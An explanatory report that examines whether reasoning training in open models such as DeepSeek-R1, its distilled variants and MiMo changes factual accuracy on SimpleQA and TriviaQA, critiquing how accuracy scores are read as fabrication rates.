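# Factual Accuracy of Open Reasoning Models Compared with Their Base and Instruct Counterparts

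## Open reasoning models, their training, and the tests of factual accuracy

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. An open reasoning model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Developers train these models mostly on mathematics, programming and logic, and it was unclear at first how that training affects factual accuracy. In early 2025, two companies published results that seemed to conflict. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 beat its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI (2025), in the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, reported more fabrication from o3 than from the older o1.

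A fabrication, which most papers call a hallucination, is a false statement that a model gives as its answer. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from the disagreement between the two companies, and several other groups tested the same question that year. These groups worked mainly with open models, because researchers can run an open reasoning model and a non-reasoning relative on the same questions. OpenAI's result compares two reasoning models, so it can't establish whether reasoning training increases fabrication. Most of the open models date from early 2025, so the findings apply to those models and not to the best ones of late 2026.

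### Base, instruct and reasoning models

Developers create a base model through pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which according to the *DeepSeek-R1* report came from web pages and e-books. Most of a model's knowledge about the world comes from pretraining. A base model only continues text, however, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Testers therefore show it a few solved examples first. Yao and colleagues used three, and included the same three in the prompts for the chat-trained models so that neither group had an advantage.

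An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, usually by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers and learns from a reward that scores them, often one that imitates human preferences. DeepSeek-V3 is the instruct model that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. In results tables, a model name with no suffix can refer to either kind of model. "DeepSeek-V3" is the instruct model, whereas "Qwen2.5-32B", from Alibaba's Qwen family, is the base model.

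A reasoning model writes a chain of thought between a pair of markers and then gives its answer. Instruct models can write intermediate steps too. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary model as tending to follow a single approach without checking it, while R1 tries several, goes back over them, and finishes with a summary of the best. Exploring several approaches is plainly useful for solving an equation. A question about who won a prize in 2010 requires much less working out, so the extra text can help only if it leads the model to recall something a direct answer would have missed, or to see that its first guess was wrong.

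### The three training pipelines

Yao and colleagues sort open reasoning models by the training they received after pretraining. Some developers apply RL alone, some apply SFT and then RL, and some apply SFT alone, using text from a stronger reasoning model.

DeepSeek used the RL-only pipeline to train R1-Zero. This pipeline needs a base model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, but no example solutions. DeepSeek put each problem into a template that asked for the reasoning first and the answer second, had the model write a batch of attempts, and scored each attempt by rule. An attempt earned one reward if its final answer matched the reference (or its code passed the tests) and another, equally weighted, for following the format. Training then made high-scoring attempts more probable, a method called RL with verifiable rewards. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's reasoning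 grew much longer, and its accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese mid-thought.

DeepSeek built R1 to fix those faults, and R1 became the standard example of a pipeline with both SFT and RL. Its training had four stages:

1. A "cold start", meaning a first round of SFT on a few thousand long reasoning examples. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several solutions to each problem, kept those that were readable and reached the right answer, had DeepSeek-V3 tidy them up, and had people check the result.
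2. RL on problems with checkable answers, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. A second and far larger round of SFT. The model from stage 2 wrote many answers to each prompt and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, including writing, translation and factual questions, partly reused from the training data of DeepSeek-V3.
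4. A second round of RL, lasting 1,700 steps. It used checkable problems throughout, and in the last 400 steps also general requests, which a separate reward model scored for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Marjanović and colleagues point out that stage 3 starts afresh from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not from the model produced in stage 2. The finished R1 therefore keeps none of the weights trained in the first two stages and uses only the text generated with them. It is a base model trained on 800,000 examples and then given a fairly short run of RL, so its training relied less on RL than its reputation suggests.

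DeepSeek used distillation-only training, which some papers call "SFT-only", on six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. It fine-tuned them on the same 800,000 examples for two or three passes, with no RL afterwards. This training increases the probability that the smaller model assigns to each next token in the stronger model's text. It doesn't evaluate the smaller model's own answers, so it can't correct the model if it learns the style of the reasoning without the knowledge behind it.

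According to the *DeepSeek-R1* report, mathematics and code make up about 75% of the 800,000 examples, while general material, which includes factual questions among other things, makes up 22%. The checkable problems for RL are also mostly mathematics and code: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 8,000 in bug fixing, 15,000 logic puzzles, and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. The science questions, mostly chemistry and biology, come closest to testing knowledge, but a model can pick the right option without being able to produce the answer unprompted. The general requests in stage 4 also include factual questions, but their answers are scored by a model trained to predict which answer is more helpful, which is a weak substitute for checking the facts.

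### Group Relative Policy Optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm used to train R1-Zero, R1, and many of the open models that followed. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward an answer will earn, then credits the model for beating the prediction. This second network is typically about as large as the model, and it must predict the final reward from unfinished text, which is unreliable when the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO removes the second network and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question.

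For one question, the model writes a group of G answers. DeepSeek used 16 for R1. A checker gives each answer a reward, which for a mathematics problem is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The "advantage" of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

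Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes this as making the model more like its correct answers and less like its others. The algorithm limits each update in two ways. It stops rewarding a change once the new probability of an answer has moved too far from the old one, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. For R1-Zero, the penalty was small (a weight of 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could drift far from its starting point over a long run.

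A right answer gets a larger advantage when right answers are rarer. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and the format reward is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is right, that answer gets +3.87 and the rest get −0.26 each. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the model then learns nothing from the question, apart from the effect of the drift penalty.

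On factual questions, the algorithm can make a model more reliably produce an answer that it already produces occasionally, but it cannot supply a fact that appears in none of the samples. In the version that scores only the outcome, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so a false statement in the reasoning is reinforced whenever the final answer is correct. Under a 1-or-0 reward, "I don't know" receives the same reward as a wrong answer.

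### Which model each reasoning model started from

The cleanest way to measure the effect of reasoning training is to test the same model before and after it. This requires knowing which model the training started from. Researchers often compare the reasoning model with a different model because the true starting model is unreleased or too expensive to run. In this report, "counterpart" means the non-reasoning model in a comparison, whether or not training started from it. The table draws on the *DeepSeek-R1* report for DeepSeek's models and on Yao and colleagues for most of the others.

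| Reasoning model | Pipeline | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL-only | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RL | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation-only | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation-only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation-only | Qwen2.5-14B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation-only | Qwen2.5-32B |
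| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation-only | Llama-3.1-8B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Distillation-only | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation-only | Qwen3-14B-Base |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT and RL | Unconfirmed; counterpart is the same model with reasoning switched off |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | SFT and RL | An unreleased base model; counterpart is GLM-4-9B, an instruct model |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT and RL | Unconfirmed; counterpart is GLM-4-32B-Base |
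| QwQ-32B | Probably SFT and RL | Probably Qwen2.5-32B |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL-only | MiMo-7B-Base |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL-only | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL-only | Qwen2.5-32B |

The two smallest distilled models started from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics. Comparing the 7B distilled model with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B therefore measures the combined effect of mathematics specialisation and distillation, either of which could have reduced the model's general knowledge. DeepSeek's table shows that the 70B distilled model started from an instruct model, but Yao and colleagues label its counterpart a base model.

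DeepSeek's headline comparison of R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is also not a before-and-after test, because DeepSeek trained both models from DeepSeek-V3-Base and reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for R1. V3 had its own round of RL as well, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) names GRPO as the algorithm. "Non-reasoning" in this literature means that a model lacks long-reasoning training, though it may have had RL. Yao and colleagues would have preferred to compare R1 with DeepSeek-V3-Base, but the 671-billion-parameter model was too expensive to run and nobody offered it as a service.

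Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that two released models may differ at once in their supervision, how they reason, how much computation they spend on an answer, and how the tester combines several attempts into one. Qwen2.5-32B is probably the best natural control in the table because both an RL-only model and a distilled one were trained from it, although their training sets came from different teams.

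### SimpleQA and TriviaQA

Most of the comparisons use two sets of questions with short factual answers. In these tests, the model has to answer from memory, without a search engine or documents.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Paid annotators wrote the questions, each of which had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time and a web page to support it. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the team kept only those on which the two agreed. A third annotator then answered a sample of 1,000, and the disagreements suggested that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

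SimpleQA was designed to be hard. Annotators could submit a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. As a result, the questions are largely about obscure details, and small open models get most of them wrong however they were trained. A change of one percentage point in a model's score is about 43 questions.

A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct response gives the full reference answer and says nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference, even if it hedges, so a wrong name followed by an admission of doubt is still incorrect. A response that neither gives the answer nor contradicts it is graded as not attempted. This usually means the model declined to answer, but the grade also covers vague replies, such as "more than 50,000" when the reference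 is 120,000. The grader appears dependable, since Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with two.

TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) is older and easier than SimpleQA. It has 95,956 questions with answers, collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is which 1961 commando film drew on the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to seize Aegean islands during the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. Questions like this contain several clues, so a model can reach the answer in more than one way, and a chain of thought may help more here than on SimpleQA.

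The set began as a reading test with about six documents attached to each question. The closed-book version leaves out the documents. Yao and colleagues ran this version on the whole validation portion, 17,944 items, but that number overstates the size of the test. It equals the sum of two lists, 9,951 questions with web documents and 7,993 with Wikipedia documents, and by Joshi and colleagues' counts, the web lists already contain every question in the collection. Many questions must therefore appear twice, and without the documents the two copies are identical. This repetition does not favour any particular model, but it makes the margin of error wider than it would be with 17,944 independent questions.

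Yao and colleagues also changed the grading. The original rule required an exact match with the reference answer or a listed alias, so it could reject a correct answer in unexpected words. They cite a question whose reference answer is "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei, where exact matching rejects "Brunei". They had Qwen3-32B judge the answers to both sets instead. This is a sensible fix, with the minor drawback that Qwen3-32B was also one of the models tested.

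Short questions with one answer test only a narrow part of factual accuracy. Wei and colleagues say they don't know whether skill at them carries over to long answers with many claims, each of which needs checking. Other test sets, such as TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA, test for different weaknesses.

### Why accuracy is not the same as fabrication

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The remaining share equals the fabrication rate only if the model never declines to answer, and models differ greatly in how often they decline.

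In an invented example, two models receive the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers 240 correctly and 360 wrongly, and declines 400. Model B answers 280 correctly and 620 wrongly, and declines 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct, out of 1,000) | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| Wrong answers, out of all 1,000 questions | 36.0% | 62.0% |
| Questions attempted | 600 | 900 |
| Wrong answers, out of attempts | 60.0% | 68.9% |

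Model B is more accurate than Model A but also fabricates far more. It attempted 300 more questions, resulting in a net increase of 40 right answers and 260 wrong ones. Reporting only accuracy would make B look like an improvement over A.

Real models show the same pattern. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o got 38.2% of SimpleQA questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right but only 36.1% wrong because it declined to answer the rest.

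The two ways of counting wrong answers can also rank models differently. The share of all questions answered wrongly shows how often a user will receive a false answer, while the share of attempted answers that are wrong shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that declined three quarters of SimpleQA, was wrong on 19.6% of all questions, about a third of GPT-4o's rate. But about 79% of the answers it did give were wrong, against roughly 61% for GPT-4o. Papers do not always state which rate they report.

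Wei and colleagues offer two ways to combine the three grades into one number. The first is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct. It gives Model A 30.0% and Model B 29.5%, a near tie that hides the difference in how often they answer wrongly. It also rewards a model for guessing whenever it is at least half sure. The second gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and minus p points for a wrong one. Model A then scores higher whenever p is above about 0.15, so a user should prefer Model B only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 15% of the benefit of a right one. That is reasonable for some uses, such as brainstorming quiz answers that somebody will look up anyway, but it would be a strange view to hold about medical questions.

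Some responses don't fit neatly into any of the three grades. Reasoning models occasionally repeat themselves until they reach the length limit without giving an answer, and Yao and colleagues include such a case among their examples of hallucination. Such a response should lower the model's accuracy, but it is not clearly a fabrication, since the model never gave an answer. In their main results, Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, so a drop in a score may reflect more false answers, more refusals or more failures to finish.

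These distinctions make the conflict of early 2025 look much smaller. OpenAI's widest gap was on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people, where o3 fabricated answers to 33% of questions and o1 to 16%. But o3 was also more accurate, at 59% against 47%. If both figures are shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones, but said it did not know the cause. DeepSeek published only the share of SimpleQA questions that each model answered correctly, 30.1% for R1 and 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, so R1 could have given either fewer or more false answers than V3.

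## Three training pipelines compared on SimpleQA and TriviaQA

In May 2025, Yao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore compared twelve open reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. They concluded that SFT followed by RL makes a model less prone to fabrication, while RL alone or distillation alone makes it more prone. Their accuracy scores differ by pipeline in roughly this way, but it is much less certain that the pipeline causes the difference, or that the scores measure fabrication at all.

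### Design

The group trained no models. It used released models that it could access through an online service or run on a single server with eight A100 GPUs. Where possible, it compared each reasoning model with the model from which training had started, and otherwise with the closest available non-reasoning model.

Every model was given the same three solved examples and then answered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and TriviaQA's 17,944 from memory. Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on, sorted the answers to both tests into SimpleQA's three grades, but the published tables include only the share of correct answers.

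The table below lists all twelve pairs. Each cell has the counterpart's accuracy, then the reasoning model's, then the change in percentage points.

| Pipeline | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 (instruct) | 23.8 → 28.5 (+4.7) | 76.8 → 79.0 (+2.2) |
| SFT and RL | Qwen3-32B | Same model, reasoning off (instruct) | 5.8 → 6.7 (+0.9) | 61.1 → 65.1 (+4.0) |
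| SFT and RL | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B (instruct) | 3.5 → 4.5 (+1.0) | 48.2 → 50.6 (+2.4) |
| SFT and RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base (base) | 8.4 → 9.0 (+0.6) | 68.1 → 70.8 (+2.7) |
| RL-only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base (base) | 4.9 → 1.8 (−3.1) | 45.4 → 15.5 (−29.9) |
| RL-only | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 5.3 → 5.9 (+0.6) | 54.5 → 34.4 (−20.1) |
| RL-only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 9.7 → 5.9 (−3.8) | 64.1 → 58.5 (−5.6) |
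| Distillation-only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 5.1 → 5.2 (+0.1) | 64.3 → 58.6 (−5.7) |
| Distillation-only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 9.7 → 7.4 (−2.3) | 64.1 → 63.0 (−1.1) |
| Distillation-only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 7.2 → 3.9 (−3.3) | 63.2 → 47.2 (−16.0) |
| Distillation-only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B (probably instruct) | 21.9 → 16.9 (−5.0) | 74.1 → 75.2 (+1.1) |
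| Distillation-only | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base (base) | 7.8 → 5.2 (−2.6) | 60.6 → 62.3 (+1.7) |

Of the 24 changes, 12 are gains and 12 are losses, so these results give no simple answer about reasoning models as a whole.

### Results by pipeline

All four models trained with SFT and then RL beat their counterparts on both tests. R1 gained the most on SimpleQA, where it led DeepSeek-V3 by 4.7 points. DeepSeek measured a similar gap of 5.2 points in its own tests, which used a different prompt and judge. The other three models gained a point or less on SimpleQA and between 2.4 and 4.0 points on TriviaQA.

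Yao and colleagues attribute these gains to the chain of thought, which lets a model write out the facts it has learned before combining them. This is plausible for TriviaQA, where questions often contain several clues. But RL-only and distilled models also write long chains of thought, so this explanation alone doesn't account for their losses.

The RL-only models did worst. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost about two thirds of its correct answers on TriviaQA, and DAPO-Qwen-32B lost accuracy on both tests. DeepMath-Zero fell by 20.1 points on TriviaQA but rose by 0.6 on SimpleQA. If RL had erased facts, accuracy should have fallen at least as much on the obscure facts in SimpleQA as on the better-known ones in TriviaQA, so some of the drop probably has another cause. Yao and colleagues suspect that RL without a cold start is unstable. They found more repetitive reasoning, and more answers that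 contradicted the reasoning, in DeepMath-Zero than in a model trained with both SFT and RL.

For the distilled models, Yao and colleagues emphasise the average of the two tests, which fell in all five pairs, by between 0.4 points (Qwen3-14B) and 9.6 points (R1-Distill-Llama-8B). The results differed by test, though. On SimpleQA, four of the five models lost between 2.3 and 5.0 points and the fifth stayed level. On TriviaQA, three lost and two gained slightly. Qwen3-14B gave a third fewer correct answers than its base model on SimpleQA but improved on TriviaQA. Perhaps distillation weakens the recall of rare facts, and reasoning makes up for it when a question contains useful clues. But the same pattern would appear if the models had learned to decline hard questions more often, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

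The training recipe also doesn't easily explain the distilled Llama 8B model's large drop in accuracy. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained it on the same examples as the 14B and 32B Qwen models, but with a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Its size may matter, since it is the smallest of the five models, or its family may matter instead, since it is the only small Llama model in the set.

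### Sampling error

Some of the SimpleQA changes are small enough to be luck. A rough check compares each change with its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two equally accurate models. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

GLM-4-Z1-32B rose from 8.4% to 9.0% on SimpleQA, a difference of about 26 questions. The formula gives a standard error of 0.61 points, so the gain is about one standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time.

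The same model's gain on TriviaQA, by contrast, is 2.7 points, more than five times its standard error of 0.49. Counting repeated questions only once leaves about 9,951 questions, and the gain is still about four standard errors.

The formula treats the two models' answers as unrelated. But both models answered the same questions and probably know many of the same facts, which would make the real standard error somewhat smaller. Calculating it would require both models' results on each question.

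By the same check, R1's gain on SimpleQA is five standard errors, GLM-4-Z1-9B's is 2.4 and Qwen3-32B's is 1.7. The three smaller gains in the SFT-and-RL group average 0.83 points with a standard error of about 0.3, so chance is unlikely to explain all three together. Still, 0.83 points is only 36 of the 4,326 questions. DeepMath-Zero's rise on SimpleQA is 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence of improvement. Every loss on SimpleQA is at least 3.8 standard errors, so the losses are real differences between the models as tested.

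### The effect of a base or an instruct counterpart

The main problem with these comparisons, more than sampling error, is that the type of counterpart differs by pipeline. Three of the four SFT-and-RL models were compared with an instruct model, while all three RL-only models and four of the five distilled ones were compared with a base model.

Developers often train instruct models to admit ignorance, which lowers their accuracy. A base model shown three questions with answers will usually produce an answer to the next question, and a few of its guesses will be right. A reasoning model can therefore seem more accurate when compared with an instruct model than when compared with a base model that has the same knowledge.

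The Qwen3 results suggest that the choice of counterpart can reverse a finding. Yao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning raised its SimpleQA score by 0.9 points, from 5.8% to 6.7%. They also found that Qwen3-14B scored 2.6 points lower than its base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which scored 7.8%. That is higher than Qwen3-32B scored in either mode, though the 14B model has less than half as many parameters. A 32B base model from the same family would presumably have scored at least as well, and comparing Qwen3-32B with it would have shown a loss of a point or more instead of a gain.

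The gain on TriviaQA is more likely to remain when the models are matched for size. Qwen3-32B with reasoning scored 4.5 points higher than Qwen3-14B-Base, though a larger base model would probably have narrowed the gap.

GLM-4-Z1-32B is the only SFT-and-RL model in the study that is compared with a base model, and its SimpleQA gain is the only one that chance could easily explain. The evidence that this pipeline improves on a base model therefore comes only from this pair's TriviaQA results.

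The choice of counterpart doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. The distilled Llama 70B model lost 5.0 points on SimpleQA, and its counterpart was probably an instruct model. Li and Ng (*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, 2025) also compared distilled Qwen and Llama models with instruct models, and found that the reasoning models fabricated much more on three benchmarks. They included R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the pair for which Yao and colleagues found a clear gain in accuracy. Since both groups tested the same pair, their disagreement over R1 must come from the tests, the scoring or how they ran the models.

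### Prompts and sampling settings

A base model's score also depends heavily on how the tester runs it. Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo* (2025), includes TriviaQA results for three of the base models that Yao and colleagues tested.

| Base model | Xiaomi's report (%) | Yao and colleagues (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-Base | 60.8 | 45.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0 | 54.5 | 5.5 |
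| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6 | 63.2 | 7.4 |

Xiaomi's figures come from exact matching, a stricter grading method that should lower scores, yet they are 5.5 to 15.4 points higher than those of Yao and colleagues. Xiaomi's prompts included five examples, two more than Yao and colleagues used, which may have helped. Yao and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness, which can turn weakly learned facts into wrong answers.

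These differences are larger than most of the changes that Yao and colleagues attribute to training. If the set-up lowered GLM-4-32B-Base's score as much as it apparently lowered Qwen2.5-7B's, a better set-up would have put the base model ahead of GLM-4-Z1-32B on TriviaQA, unless the reasoning model's score had also risen. It is safe to conclude that MiMo's score fell, but not by how much. Yao and colleagues report two figures for its base model, 45.4% in the main results and 53.9% in a later table whose other entries match the TriviaQA scores. Depending on which of the three available figures is right, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost about 30, 38 or 45 points.

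Putting the same three examples in every prompt may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. DeepSeek found that examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, and it advises users to describe the problem directly instead. The effect on R1 here seems small. R1 scored 1.6 points lower on SimpleQA than in DeepSeek's own tests, but DeepSeek-V3, which should not have the same weakness, also scored 1.1 points lower.

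There is no such check for the other reasoning models. The distilled models were trained on text produced during R1's training, so they may share its sensitivity to examples in the prompt. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL on mathematics and code, without any instruction tuning. A chat message containing three trivia questions with answers and then a fourth question is very different from those RL tasks, so some of the model's accuracy losses could be due to the unfamiliar format.

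The sampling settings also differed within pairs. Yao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 at a temperature of 0.7 (a higher temperature makes less probable words more likely), the distilled Qwen models at 0.6 and DAPO-Qwen-32B at 1.0. Top-p, which restricts the choice to the most probable words, was 0.8 for Qwen2.5, 0.95 for the distilled models and 0.7 for DAPO-Qwen-32B. Each model may well work best at its own settings, but using different settings means the comparison measures the effects of training and settings together.

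### From accuracy to fabrication

Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, but their tables leave out refusals, so false answers could rise even when accuracy improves. R1 answered about 203 more SimpleQA questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3. If it also declined 300 fewer questions, it would have given about 97 more false answers. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, any drop in refusals of more than 26 questions would also mean more false answers.

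The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites two studies which found that RL makes models less likely to abstain, even on questions that have no answer. Some of the gains in the SFT-and-RL group could therefore come simply from more frequent guessing.

The losses are also ambiguous, because unfinished answers lower accuracy just as wrong ones do. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's 30-point loss on TriviaQA might come mostly from false names and dates or mostly from unfinished text. Both fail the user, but only false names and dates could mislead anyone. Publishing the counts for all three grades would have resolved most of this ambiguity.

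### Other differences between the groups

Even if the scores did measure fabrication, the three groups differ in more than their pipelines. R1 has 671 billion parameters, while the RL-only models have 7, 7 and 32 billion. The models also come from different companies and research groups and were pretrained on different data.

The models also differ in purpose. Yao and colleagues describe SFT followed by RL as the standard pipeline for commercial flagship models, and RL without a cold start as mostly a way to make intermediate models that generate training text for other models. A company preparing a flagship for the public has reason to train it on general requests, as DeepSeek did with R1, and those requests included factual questions.

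Xiaomi trained MiMo-7B-RL-Zero without a cold start, using only 100,000 mathematics problems and 30,000 programming problems. It rewarded only correct solutions and removed the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. If R1 handles trivia better relative to its counterparts than MiMo-7B-RL-Zero does, the cold start could be responsible, but so could R1's training on factual questions, its training on general requests, or its drift penalty.

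Comparing pipelines that start from the same model is a better test, and the study does this for one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled version scored 7.4% on SimpleQA and 63.0% on TriviaQA, and the RL-only version scored 5.9% and 58.5%. Both scored below the base model, and RL alone lowered accuracy more than distillation did. The study includes no model trained from that base with both SFT and RL. QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own reasoning model, probably fits that description, but Yao and colleagues didn't test it.

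Xiaomi's models would have allowed a cleaner version of the same test. The company released four from one pretraining run:

- the base model
- the base model after SFT on about 500,000 examples
- the base model after RL alone (MiMo-7B-RL-Zero)
- the SFT model after RL (MiMo-7B-RL)

Yao and colleagues ran only the base model and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Running all four MiMo-7B models would have varied the pipeline while keeping the size, developer and pretraining the same. Xiaomi compared all four on mathematics and programming, where the full pipeline did best. On the 2024 AIME problems, MiMo-7B-RL scored 68.2%, the SFT model 58.7% and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero 56.4%, but these scores are weak evidence about factual recall.

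MiMo complicates even this set, because its base model was pretrained on a good deal of reasoning. Xiaomi raised mathematics and code to about 70% of the data in the second stage of pretraining. In the third, it added synthetic answers to mathematics, programming and creative-writing questions, which made up about 10% of the mixture. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is RL-only in the sense that it had no separate SFT stage, but its pretraining included worked solutions.

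DeepSeek's RL-only model, R1-Zero, is evidence against the claim that RL alone damages factual accuracy. In DeepSeek's tests, it scored 30.3% on SimpleQA and R1 scored 30.1%. R1-Zero is also the only RL-only model of its size discussed here, so the poor results of the other RL-only models could come from their small size, narrow training data or both.

### The study's stated limits and its later use

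Yao and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They could not afford to run full-scale RL, so they could not control for the pretraining text, the instruction data or the length of training. They list prompt structure and data quality as other possible causes, and call for experiments that fix the data, the number of updates and the other training settings. They also accept that a language model judge may be biased, and that results on short questions may not extend to long answers, conversations or answers based on retrieved documents.

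Their conclusion that the RL-only and distillation-only pipelines are the main causes of hallucination in reasoning models is too strong given those caveats. Comparing released models can show that the groups differ, and it does here, but it can't identify which of the many differences between them is responsible.

Later surveys interpret the study differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites it among the work "consistently finding" higher rates of hallucination in reasoning models. This omits all eight gains in the SFT-and-RL group. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports the split between pipelines accurately. It contrasts the result with Li and Ng's finding that RL often increases fabrication even after SFT, and treats the effect of the full pipeline as still disputed.

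## DeepSeek-R1's factual accuracy at each stage of training

Yao and colleagues had to compare models from different developers, so they could not separate the effect of the pipeline from other differences. DeepSeek was better placed to do this because R1, R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 all come from one base model, and it saved copies of R1 partway through training. The first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* report gave factual scores only for the finished R1 and the models DeepSeek compared it with. *Nature* later published a longer, peer-reviewed version, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes as an update of the January preprint. This version adds scores for R1-Zero and for three intermediate checkpoints of R1, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

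### The scores

DeepSeek tested short factual answers with SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a similar set of questions written in Chinese and scored with the same three grades. One of the Chinese questions is about which type of acute hepatitis a medicinal herb can treat. The table combines the scores for each stage with those in the report's supplementary material for DeepSeek-V3 and its base model.

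| Model | Starting point | Last training applied | SimpleQA correct (%) | Chinese SimpleQA correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | – | Pretraining | 20.1 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3 | V3-Base | SFT, then RL | 24.9 | 68.0 |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL on checkable problems | 30.3 | 66.4 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | Cold start (SFT on a few thousand examples) | 17.8 | 58.8 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL on checkable problems | 28.2 | 64.2 |
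| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL on checkable problems and general requests | 30.1 | 63.7 |

On SimpleQA, the two checkpoints whose last training stage was SFT score 17.8% and 24.9%, while the three reasoning models whose last stage was RL score between 28.2% and 30.3%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance can't explain the gap between the two groups. Chance could explain the order of R1-Zero and R1, whose scores differ by about nine questions.

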